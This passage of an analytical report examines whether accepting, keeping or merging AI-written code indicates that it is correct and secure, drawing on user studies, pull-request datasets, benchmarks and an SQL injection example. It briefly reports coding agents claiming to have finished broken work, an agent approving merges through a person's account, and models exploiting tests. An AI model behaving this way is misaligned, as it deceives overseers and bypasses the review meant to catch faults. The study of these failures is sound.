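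These results are less certain than the many later citations suggest. The control group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about 7 percentage points of that group's results. After adjusting for experience and for the number of tests, the groups did not differ significantly on any single task. Across all five tasks, having the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but this effect just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

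Perry and colleagues also report their database results inconsistently. They write that 36% of the assistant group and 7% of the control group produced code open to SQL injection, a statistically significant difference. But their full breakdown of the answers puts the control group's figure at 21%, and with 14 people in that group, the difference would no longer be significant.

On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than participants without it did. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote insecure answers trusted it more than people who wrote secure ones. On the folder task, their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5, respectively.

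Perry and colleagues also recorded how often participants copied the assistant's output, which they treated as acceptance. Participants without security experience copied 25% of outputs on the database task and 22% on the encryption task, compared with 7% and 9% for those with experience. The two groups hardly differed on the other tasks. The experienced participants may have recognized insecure code, or they may have preferred to write their own. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often they copied secure outputs and how often they copied insecure ones (H and F in the earlier calculations).

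Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. This doesn't prove that participants found and repaired flaws, since some may have ignored the assistant. But because few secure answers were largely unchanged suggestions, high retention would have been a poor sign of security in this experiment.

One participant in the signing task received insecure code that worked except for a missing line to load the library it used. The participant added the line, wrote tests that passed and submitted the answer, having checked only whether the code worked.

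### Where the bugs in the C experiment came from

Sandoval and colleagues asked students to write C functions that add, remove, sort through and save the items on a shopping list. Serious mistakes are easy to make in C because programmers must manage memory by hand. Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading all the submissions, without knowing which group had written them, and recorded every security bug they found.

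They then tested whether the assistant group had more than 10% more severe bugs per line, the largest increase they considered tolerable. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). Later papers sometimes misread the result. Klemmer and colleagues, for example, write that assistance caused "only 10% more security bugs". The 10% was a limit the researchers chose in advance, and the assistant group's average was lower than the control group's.

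The comparison depends on the measure, because the assistant group wrote longer programs, which lowers the number of bugs per line. Per compiling function, the assistant group had 2.21 severe bugs compared with 2.09 in the control group, about 6% more. It also got more functions to compile (204 compared with 139), and those functions contained more severe bugs in total (451 compared with 290). An assistant can therefore increase the number of vulnerabilities while leaving the quality of code almost unchanged, because people finish more code with it.

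The researchers traced each of the assistant group's 564 bugs to its source. The students wrote 60% of the code themselves and introduced 63% of the bugs. The assistant's suggestions made up 34% of the code and accounted for 36% of the bugs, including 20% of all bugs that were in suggestions students edited after accepting them. Accepted suggestions were thus about as buggy as the students' own code.

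If the students had been good at rejecting or repairing insecure suggestions, their code should have been safer than the model's unfiltered output. Sandoval and colleagues had the same model write ten complete programs by itself, keeping whatever compiled, and checked five of them for security bugs. The five had 2.02 severe bugs per compiling function, slightly fewer than the 2.21 for the students who used the assistant. Five programs are too few for a precise comparison, but they show no sign that the students' choices made the code more secure.

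They also followed one bug from suggestion to finished program. A function that stores an item's name should make its own copy. If it only records where the original is in memory, the program may later read memory that has been freed for other uses, which attackers can sometimes exploit. In the results, 24 participants had this bug in their final code. The figures for these participants add up to 230 suggestions containing the bug, of which they accepted 53, or 23%. For 17 of the 24, the bug first appeared in a suggestion.

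The 77% rejection rate may not reflect vigilance, because the assistant made a new suggestion whenever a participant paused, and people could reject one just by continuing to type. One participant received 69 suggestions containing the bug, accepted five of them and submitted a program that contained it four times, which someone who had recognized the bug is unlikely to have done. The count may also leave out people who noticed the bug and avoided it. The study has no matching acceptance rate for safe versions of the same code, so it gives a rough value for F without the H needed to interpret it.

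### Why the two results differ

Much of the difference probably comes from how well people did without help. The students in the C experiment made memory mistakes about as often as the model did, so accepting its code could not make theirs much worse. In the other experiment, several tasks depended on choosing a safe library or knowing about a particular pitfall. The control group could look these up, and on the folder task some people found the safe method by searching online. Perry and colleagues suspect that participants with an assistant searched less. The assistant did no clear harm on their own C task, which also supports this explanation.

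The form of help also differed. Participants who copied a whole answer often accepted its choice of library and method, while students who received completions of at most a few lines made more of these decisions themselves. The model's strength is a less likely explanation, because the participants who did worse had the stronger model.

Both experiments, like GitHub's trial of code quality, measured finished code, so their results depend on the model as well as on what its users notice. Today's models pass most of Veracode's SQL injection tests, so if the database task were repeated, the group with an assistant might well write more secure code than the group without one, even if developers had become no better at spotting flaws.

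### What developers say and what they do

Between July 2023 and March 2024, Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals, and they also analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. The interviewees had almost 15 years of experience on average, and all dealt with security at least sometimes. They generally mistrusted AI suggestions and said they checked them much as they would check a colleague's code. They still used assistants widely for security-critical work, including looking for vulnerabilities and planning defenses against attacks.

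Some interviewees' comments suggest limits to this caution. One said the small functions they generated raised no security concerns at all. Another could imagine asking ChatGPT for code in Rust, a language they hardly knew, without being able to tell whether it was correct. Klemmer and colleagues warn that interviewees may exaggerate how much they check.

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) compared what developers said about security with what they did. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed 15 professional developers with one to five years of experience. Fourteen of the developers then did a programming task with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, while a researcher watched. The developers could add a page that lets users update their profiles, set up a new project, or fix a fault that mixed up different users' uploaded files. The instructions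 did not mention security.

None of the 14 mentioned it in their first prompt either, even though they had just discussed it during the session. (One passage in the paper implies that two did, but several others say that nobody did.) Many had expressed doubts about AI code in the interview, and most rated their trust in it between 4 and 7 out of 10.

Only two of the 14 participants found security problems that the task had not pointed out, and only one of them did so by reading the code. That participant saw that the code for updating profiles took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit another user's profile by changing a number. The other fixed the assigned fault and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent identified a risk that attackers could overload the system, which the developer admitted they had not considered.

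Two out of 14 is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate. The participants chose different tasks, which may have contained different numbers of problems, and nobody did the same work without AI. The stakes were also low. One developer was satisfied with the result but said they wouldn't have been in their actual job. However, being interviewed and observed should have made people more careful than usual.

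Years of experience did not predict who found a problem. The developer who spotted the profile flaw had worked for about two years, and more senior participants missed serious issues. Bappy and colleagues conclude that specific security knowledge and a habit of asking about security mattered more than experience. This is only a plausible guess because it rests on two successes, but it fits the copying rates in Perry and colleagues' experiment.

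The interviewees in the 2024 study were more experienced and more involved in security, so they may really have checked more. But a difference between groups can't explain the mismatch between what developers said and did in the later study, because the same people expressed concern about security and then left it out of their prompts. Similarly, only 1% of prompts in Perry and colleagues' experiment mentioned security or safety, although participants knew that the problems were about security. One developer told Bappy and colleagues that AI tools had made them lazy and that security took "a backseat" in their head.

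A likely reason is that people tell an assistant what the program should do, and plan to deal with security when they review the result. Bappy and colleagues call this a shift from preventive to reactive security. This approach could work if people reviewed the code and knew what to look for, but 12 of the 14 either did not review it for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

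### Warnings and security instructions

A good warning about insecure suggestions lowers F, the chance that a developer accepts insecure code, which makes acceptance a better sign that code is secure. Better instructions can get the model to make fewer insecure suggestions, which makes the accepted code safer, but acceptance may remain just as poor a sign of security.

In an experiment summarized by Bappy and colleagues, Serafini and colleagues altered ChatGPT's answers to make them insecure and tested the effect of warnings. This design shows more directly than the earlier experiments how people respond to flawed code. Developers often trusted the insecure answers, including suggestions to use MD5, an outdated method of scrambling data that is no longer safe for protecting passwords. Security prompts and warning messages reduced their use of insecure code. Bappy and colleagues don't give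 the size of the effect, and a warning may become less effective once developers have seen it hundreds of times at work.

Evidence is mixed on whether prompting a model to write secure code helps. Among the studies Andročec reviews, Tony and colleagues found that security-focused prompts substantially reduced weaknesses in Python code from GPT models, but Kharma and colleagues found no significant reduction in the number of vulnerabilities across five models and four programming languages. On BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications, a general reminder about security helped reasoning models but not others.

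Andročec then ran a larger experiment with coding agents, published in November 2026. He wrote descriptions of 100 web applications and had both Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, build each one twice. The second prompt added a paragraph of security requirements, such as safe database queries, properly protected passwords and checks that users can change only their own data. The same automatic scanners then examined all 400 applications.

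The paragraph reduced scanner warnings by about 35%, from roughly 20 per application to between 13 and 14, and worked about equally well with both agents. High-severity warnings about code the agents wrote themselves fell from 103 to 54. A team could add the paragraph to every request automatically, so the benefit would not depend on developers remembering security.

However, Andročec did not confirm that any of the warnings were exploitable vulnerabilities. Most of the reduction was in warnings about settings that scanners can easily check, such as missing security headers (instructions that tell a browser how to handle a page safely). A flaw like the one in the profile page is harder for a scanner to recognize, so the experiment provides less evidence about whether the paragraph prevents such flaws.

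The security paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside software packages that the applications installed directly, from about three to more than six. High-severity warnings about known vulnerabilities in packages rose from 198 to 344. Andročec compared matching applications and found no increase in warnings per package, so the extra warnings came from having more packages. Some were unnecessary. Among JavaScript applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 95% of the versions with the security paragraph included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 45% of the others.

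Developers are unlikely to notice this by reading the application's code, because the vulnerable software is in packages that the added packages rely on. Three added packages accounted for all the high-severity package warnings that appeared only in the versions with the security paragraph. Twelve applications used safer alternatives and had no such warnings, while the 67 that used at least one riskier package had an average of five. Andročec made this comparison after seeing the results, and the agents chose the packages themselves, so the comparison needs a proper test. If it holds, naming suitable packages in the instructions would remove much of the added risk.

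The benefit may also be smaller when an agent changes existing software, which already has many of the basic security settings. On SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests in real open-source projects, only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure. Telling the agents about possible vulnerabilities did not solve the problem.

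## Is code that developers keep or merge less defective?

Developers accept a suggestion quickly, but they decide whether to commit or merge the code later, usually after running it and sometimes after a colleague has read it. If people catch faults before then, the code they keep or merge should have fewer faults than the code they first accept.

### Why vendors count retained code

GitHub realized that a high acceptance rate can simply mean that suggestions are short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer accepts 40 of 100 suggestions from one version of an assistant, each 10 characters long, and 15 of 50 suggestions from another version, each 80 characters long. The first version has the higher acceptance rate, 40% compared with 30%, but contributes only 400 characters, while the second contributes 1,200. Even if the developer later deletes a third of the second version's code,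 800 characters remain. GitHub now counts accepted and retained characters, which would favor the second version, but its customer dashboard still reports the acceptance rate for completions.

A vendor can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Cognition's *The Golden Metrics* makes this criticism of Copilot, which competes with Cognition's products. Cognition proposes measuring "characters per opportunity", the amount of code a tool contributes each time it could have made a suggestion, and argues that vendors can't artificially inflate this figure.

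Neither measure accounts for correctness, however. A wordy function scores higher than a short one that does the same job, and code with an unnoticed bug scores as well as correct code.

### Retention and security in SWE-chat

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) compared the code that agents wrote with the code that developers committed. Their September 2026 dataset contains almost 18,000 agent sessions, about 69% of which used Claude Code, from 707 public repositories whose developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions. They replayed each agent edit, labelled every line as the agent's or older code, and checked which of the agent's lines were in the resulting commit.

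Overall, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit. Developers deleted about 30%, and agents replaced most of the other uncommitted lines. The researchers checked 100 of the deletions by hand and found that developers had discarded the code in 92 cases, since it had not reappeared in any form.

To measure security, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on each project before and after every commit. They counted the new findings in the files that the commit changed.

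| Who wrote the committed code | Share of sessions | Agent code that reached a commit | New security findings per 1,000 lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | 25.0% | n/a | 0.12 |
| Developer and agent together | 33.9% | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent, over 99% of lines (vibe coding) | 41.1% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Developers kept the largest share of the agent's code in vibe coding, which also had by far the highest rate of security findings. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher retention is hard to interpret. The agent's code may have suited the request better, or users may have looked at it less closely. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts, and they objected about as often in vibe coding as in the other modes. These objections don't necessarily show that users read the code, since a user can object to a misplaced button without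 reading any.

The security gap is less certain than it appears in the table. One Semgrep rule produced 33% of the findings across all modes. It flags build scripts that refer to an outside component by a version label, because whoever controls the component can move the label to different code. The risk is real, but it concerns how a project is set up. If people mostly vibe code new projects, which need new build scripts, this rule could account for much of the gap.

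The baseline is also odd. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely higher than the 0.12 for code written only by developers. If the overall rate pools the three modes, vibe coding supplied at most about 6% of the added lines, even though it made up 41% of the sessions. Developers probably didn't type that much more code than agents produced. Some of their commits may have included copied libraries or data files, in which Semgrep would find little, making human-written code look safer than it is.

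The researchers also scanned only committed code, so the results don't show whether the lines developers kept were safer than the lines they deleted. Vibe coders may have deleted the worst code and still ended up with more findings because they started with riskier code. Comparing kept and deleted lines would require scanning both, which would give values of H and F for retention.

All the developers volunteered their logs, and 16% of the sessions came from the repository of Entire.io, the company that makes the logging tool. The tool usually saved no log when a developer completely abandoned an agent's work, so the true retention rate is probably lower. The retention figures cover only the 48% of sessions in which the researchers could clearly match lines to commits.

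In the April 2026 version of the dataset, 44.3% of agent code reached a commit. That share later rose to 59.4%. Better models may explain part of the rise, but the number of repositories also more than tripled, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%.

### Which pull requests maintainers merge

Much of the research on merging uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 76.8% of 31,268 closed pull requests from agents and 82.8% of 6,135 from humans.

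The average for agents combines products with very different results. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) also used AIDev and looked for reverts (commits that undo earlier changes) in the 90 days after each merge. The merged shares below are calculated from Kraishan's counts, with pull requests that were still open included in the totals.

| Author | Share merged | Share of merged changes reverted |
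|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Humans | 76% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |

Agents with higher merge rates tended to have fewer reverts. This is some of the better evidence that acceptance can rank models by quality, at least when the people accepting the code have to maintain it. But only Codex and Devin differed from humans by more than chance could easily explain. Kraishan identified reverts by their commit messages and checked only the file that each pull request had changed most, so some of those reverts may have undone somebody else's work.

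Users also choose which tasks to give each agent. Small routine changes are easier to merge and less likely to need undoing, so an agent that gets more of them will look better on both measures. Careful review probably doesn't explain Codex's results, since AIDev has review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's.

A rejection is weak evidence that the code was bad. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected clear failures by the agent. It also cites a study by Alam and colleagues in which the most common causes of rejection were failed tests and another pull request having already solved the problem. Of these two causes, only failed tests are evidence about whether the code was correct.

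Whether a pull request is merged can also depend on who wrote it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares pull requests from agents, almost all from Devin, with those from humans in five projects. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans'. Someone other than the author reviewed or commented on about nine in ten pull requests in each group, but such reviewers approved only 35% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 53% of the humans'. About 95% of the approved pull requests in each group were merged.

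In one of these projects, crewAI, maintainers merged a human's proposal to delete some code, but the same deletion stalled without approval when a bot account proposed it. The quality of the code can't explain that difference. Maintainers may reasonably trust a person to deal with any problems later, but if they do, the merge rate partly measures trust in the author.

Humans' higher merge rate partly reflects who has permission to merge. Of the human pull requests that no other person had approved, 61% were still merged, usually by their authors, compared with only 12% of unapproved agent pull requests.

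Maintainers seem to be somewhat stricter with security changes. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) found 675 security-related pull requests from agents in AIDev. Maintainers merged 354 and closed 219 without merging, so they merged 62% of those they had decided on. The merge rate for closed agent pull requests in general was 76.8%, although the mix of agents may differ.

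Semgrep found new weaknesses in 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%), even though most were meant to improve security. The most common weakness was a text-search pattern that an attacker could make run extremely slowly. Maintainers still merged many of the flawed pull requests. They rejected the one with the most findings (109), but rejections were often due to inactivity or missing tests.

Rabbi and colleagues also found that well-written commit messages made little difference to whether maintainers merged the code. This is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers approve code because it looks polished, since a commit message is only one part of what they see.

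Reviewers may have more to catch in AI-written code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so benefits when AI code appears risky, used automated tools to examine 470 pull requests. According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, the tools flagged an average of 10.83 issues per pull request written with AI and 6.45 per pull request in the rest. Longer pull requests would produce more issues even if the code were equally good.

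*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents. Some agents' fixes added many more code quality issues than others', but these differences largely disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the amount of code changed. They conclude that merging does not reliably reflect quality. Their results show that maintainers merge code with detectable problems, but without a sample of rejected fixes, they can't show whether the code maintainers turned down was worse.

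### Faults after merging

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how often merged code soon needed a fix. They searched AIDev for later pull requests that appeared within 30 days, were labelled as fixes and changed at least one of the same files. Two people classified a sample of these as real repairs or unrelated work on the same file, and a language model classified the rest. One of the researchers rechecked the model's classifications and found that 90% of the repairs it had identified were real.

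Developers or agents repaired 3.68% of the merged pull requests from agents and 2.34% of those from humans. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the first repairs came within a week. Over 95% of merged pull requests from both groups had no confirmed repair in the first month, but a month is too short for some faults to appear, including most vulnerabilities.

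The difference may partly reflect how people work with agents. Agents opened 69.6% of the repairs to their own code, and users may report more small faults when an agent can fix them in minutes. A human might correct a small mistake in their own code as part of their next piece of work, and this method could miss that correction.

It was also hard to tell at merge time which agent pull requests would need repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared four signals available at that point and found almost no overall difference between pull requests that needed repair and those that didn't. Within a project, though, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing repair. Several rounds of changes before merging may indicate a difficult task.

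Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as humans' lines (an estimated 11% higher, with an interval from 15% lower to 45% higher). However, bug fixes changed or removed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, with an interval from 5% to 112% higher. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed or removed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans' lines.

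If these results are right, developers can keep two groups of code at the same rate even though one contains more faults. In this study, agents' lines were less likely to be replaced during formatting, releases and changes to build settings. This offset some of the extra bug fixes, so overall retention differed little.

Agents' commits also introduced 14% more security findings per line than humans' commits, and 51% more of the most severe findings. These gaps are much smaller than the gap between vibe coding and human-only work in SWE-chat, possibly because Xia and Miller adjusted for differences between repositories.

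Xia and Miller then compared projects. Each additional 10 percentage points in the share of a project's pull requests merged without review was associated with later commits replacing agents' lines about 6% faster relative to humans' lines. This suggests that review removes some weak code before it is merged. The evidence is thin, because the result is barely statistically significant and the six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Teams that skip review may also differ in other ways, such as by working on prototypes they expect to rewrite.

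*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than humans' to introduce bugs. It identified bug fixes by searching commit messages for keywords, then traced the repaired lines back to the commits that introduced them. Kraishan also found possible security weaknesses in a smaller share of agents' pull requests (2.9%) than of humans' (4.6%), using a list of suspicious text patterns.

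Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, show how much such results depend on method. They analysed 854,139 lines from 215 repositories in 88 defensible ways, varying, for example, how they tracked a line and what they counted as a change. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in nearly every analysis. For Devin, which works more independently, whether the code lasted as long as human code depended on the method.

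The results depended heavily on whether the researchers treated each line as independent. If a maintainer deletes a 3,000-line file, that is one decision, but a simple statistical test counts it as 3,000. Treating lines as independent, the researchers found that Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across repositories. That number fell to 3 when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, no more than they found after shuffling the labels at random.

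Rahman and colleagues also tested methods for identifying why code had changed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, keyword rules scored 0.38 against human judgments, while language models scored about 0.7, roughly the same as a second person. This weakens the finding that agents introduce slightly fewer bugs, because that finding relied on keywords. It also casts some doubt on Xia and Miller's 49%, because they used rules first and a language model only for unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the result depended on the classifier. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' comparison of repairs is more convincing because people and a tested language model read the actual changes.

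*Will It Survive?* (2026), which studied the same repositories, found that a file's size and recent activity predicted changes to agents' code better than the code itself did. A faulty function can therefore outlast a correct one if developers rarely edit the file it is in.

These studies mostly compare agents with humans, but showing whether merged code is less defective requires comparing it with rejected code. Researchers could estimate that difference by running the same hidden tests and security checks on both, or by having reviewers judge changes whose faults the researchers already know.

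### How much checking lies behind an approval

Merging can filter out only the faults that a person or tool checks for. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Duma and colleagues in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. In the GitHub data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, merged agent pull requests without human review had become much rarer by early 2026. But Xia and Miller cite evidence that reviews become less frequent and less thorough as teams adopt agents. Given this conflicting evidence, it is unclear whether merging is a better signal now than it was in 2025.

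The survey by Wu and colleagues, published in November 2026, asked 203 users of coding agents how they review the code. They could choose several answers:

| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the diff, the list of changed lines | 56% |
| Focus on understanding the approach | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or similar checks | 38% |
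| Ask another developer to review | 21% |
| Use another AI tool | 12% |

Since 44% did not say they inspect the changed lines, many commits may contain code that the developer has never read. Not reading the code could be sensible for a page whose behavior is easy to test, but few respondents said they relied on tests either. 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. Respondents also knew the output was unreliable. For example, 41% often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

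The sample was not representative, and the researchers screened out careless and suspicious submissions, keeping only 203 of 583. If respondents overstated how much they check, the true figures would be worse.

Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Among respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. However, respondents who inspected diffs reported more care with four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands.

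Approval records can also be wrong about who approved a merge. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, reports that for 71 of 263 merges at one start-up, an agent had submitted the only approval through a person's account.

Users approve 97% of an agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate could be correct. But Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests without reading them, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

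Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have encouraged some care, and the dangerous commands were meant to be obvious.

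The testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. If they would have approved 97% of safe ones, an approval would raise the odds that a command is safe by only about 12%, while a refusal would make the odds that it is dangerous about four and a half times higher. Vendors could therefore learn more from the few requests that users refuse than from the many they approve.

Users are more selective about plans, which describe what an agent intends to do before it starts, and reject 39% of them, according to Anthropic. Some may reject a plan because they changed their minds, and a good plan can still lead to faulty code. But a plan is short, written in plain language and about the user's own goals, so users can judge it without having to find a bug in hundreds of changed lines.

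## Does running the code reveal what the developer missed?

The argument from use relies on running the code to correct developers' mistakes, because a developer who misses a fault while reading can still see the program fail. How well this works depends on which faults appear when the code runs, who sees them, and whether anyone can still trace them to the accepted suggestion.

### From compiling to attack

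| Stage | What it can reveal | Who sees it first | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Misspelled names, missing libraries, mismatched types of data | The developer or agent | Seconds |
| Trial run | Crashes and visibly wrong results for the inputs tried | The developer or agent | Minutes |
| Tests | Wrong results for inputs that someone thought to include | The developer, agent or team | Minutes to hours |
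| Production use | Faults that need real data, heavy traffic or unusual settings | Users, then whoever handles their complaints | Days to years |
| Attack | Flaws that need hostile input | The attacker, and sometimes nobody else | Months, years or never |

The times are approximate and depend on the language. A Java compiler rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist, but Python usually raises an error only when it runs that line. A mistake in rarely run Python code can therefore stay hidden for months.

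The first three stages usually happen before a commit, but later feedback often reaches someone other than the developer who accepted the suggestion. For example, a customer whose order disappears complains to support, and an engineer who never saw the suggestion fixes the code. Unless the company traces the repaired line back to the assistant, its logs still show the accepted suggestion as a success. Attackers who find a flaw are unlikely to report it.

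Even a trial run helps only with faults that the person trying the program can see. When Zhuo and colleagues let people try two programs before voting, the votes seemed to depend at least partly on what the programs did. A photo gallery with overlapping pictures will lose votes in such a comparison, but a gallery that lets visitors delete each other's pictures looks the same as a safe one.

### A login that passes its tests

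Suppose a developer asks for a login function and an assistant proposes this simplified Python code:

```python
def log_in(db, name, password):
    query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
             "' AND password_hash = '" + hash_password(password) + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchone()
```

The function joins the visitor's name and a scrambled form of the password into a database command. If both match a record, the database returns that user's ID. The developer tries the function and then writes three tests, which all pass. They check that the right password works, that a wrong password fails, and that an unknown name fails.

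A visitor then enters `alice' --` as the name and any password at all. The database receives this command:

```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password_hash = '...'
```

The quotation mark after `alice` ends the name, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line, including the password check, into a comment. The database ignores comments, so the visitor gets into Alice's account.

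A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately:

```python
def log_in(db, name, password):
    query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password_hash = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (name, hash_password(password))).fetchone()
```

The question marks are placeholders. Whatever the visitor types, the database treats it only as a value to look for, so it searches for a user whose name is literally `alice' --` and finds nobody. One more test would have caught the flaw:

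```python
def test_name_cannot_skip_password_check(db):
    add_user(db, "alice", "right-password")
    assert log_in(db, "alice' --", "wrong-password") is None
```

This test fails with the first version and passes with the second. But a developer has to know about the attack to write the test, and someone who knows about the attack would probably have rejected the original suggestion.

The test can also pass after a bad repair. If the developer makes the function reject any name with two hyphens in a row, the test passes, but a visitor can still get in by entering the name `alice' OR 'a'='b`. The database evaluates AND before OR, so it applies the password check only to the part after OR and accepts any record with the name alice. The parameterised query stops both attacks.

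Ordinary use sometimes exposes this flaw. If the site allows apostrophes in usernames, a user called O'Brien will get an error because the apostrophe ends the name too early. A developer who investigates the error may recognize the cause, perhaps months after accepting the code. On a site that allows only letters and numbers in usernames, honest users would never trigger the error.

### How much passing tests proves

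More tests can help a great deal in finding faults in normal behavior. HumanEval, a benchmark of small Python problems, averages only 7.7 tests for each of its 164 tasks, according to *Enhancing LLM Code Generation* (2025). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates more test inputs with a language model and by altering existing ones. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has 80 times as many tests and exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original ones.

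The models in that study are now out of date, but arithmetic explains the result. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer for 1% of randomly chosen inputs. It has about a 93% chance of passing 7.7 random tests, but only a 0.2% chance of passing 80 times as many. More random tests would do little to expose the flaw in the login function, because finding it requires an input that resembles an attack, such as `alice' --`, which a random generator is very unlikely to produce.

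Larger projects also have requirements that their tests don't cover. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects and scores an agent's solution by running tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR investigated how many of these solutions the projects would accept. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

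Project maintainers accepted between a third and a half as many AI patches as passed the tests. But maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. After METR adjusted for this, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower than on the tests.

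Maintainers rejected some of the patches because they had bugs, failed to solve the problem or broke other code. They rejected others only because the code was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions, so the 24-point gap exaggerates how often passing patches were faulty. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, which a test score wouldn't show.

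The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism the way a human contributor normally would, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable code. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and the newest model dates from 2025.

Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. METR had maintainers review a sample of failed patches for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one problem. Failures may be less informative on other benchmarks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every acceptable solution.

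Models may also have seen the answers during training, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes as a growing problem with the benchmark. A model that remembers a solution can pass the tests without being able to solve a similar problem in a company's private code. Some models also learn to exploit the tests.

### Programs that work but are not secure

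Some benchmarks test the same program for both function and security, which shows how often working code is vulnerable. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks that involve writing the server side of web applications. It runs functional tests and then real attacks, including SQL injection. The best model in the original study wrote correct programs for about 60% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded against roughly half of the correct programs.

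Newer models seem to do better than those in the original study. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, in which 56.1% of programs were both correct and secure. The share rose to 68.6% when the prompt named the weaknesses that the benchmark would test. Farinha also ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on 28 of the applications in each of two Python frameworks. Of the correct programs, 16 of 23 in one framework and 18 of 24 in the other withstood every attack. These samples are small and cover a narrower set of tasks than the original study.

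Farinha's main experiment shows that functional tests can count against safer code. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 with the standard prompt and with one that included security requirements selected for each task from a manual Farinha wrote. The requirements were selected without knowledge of BaxBench's tests.

| Result for 28 applications | Standard prompt | With security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 26 | 21 |
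| Correct and secure | 17 | 18 |
| Secure share of correct programs | 65% | 86% |

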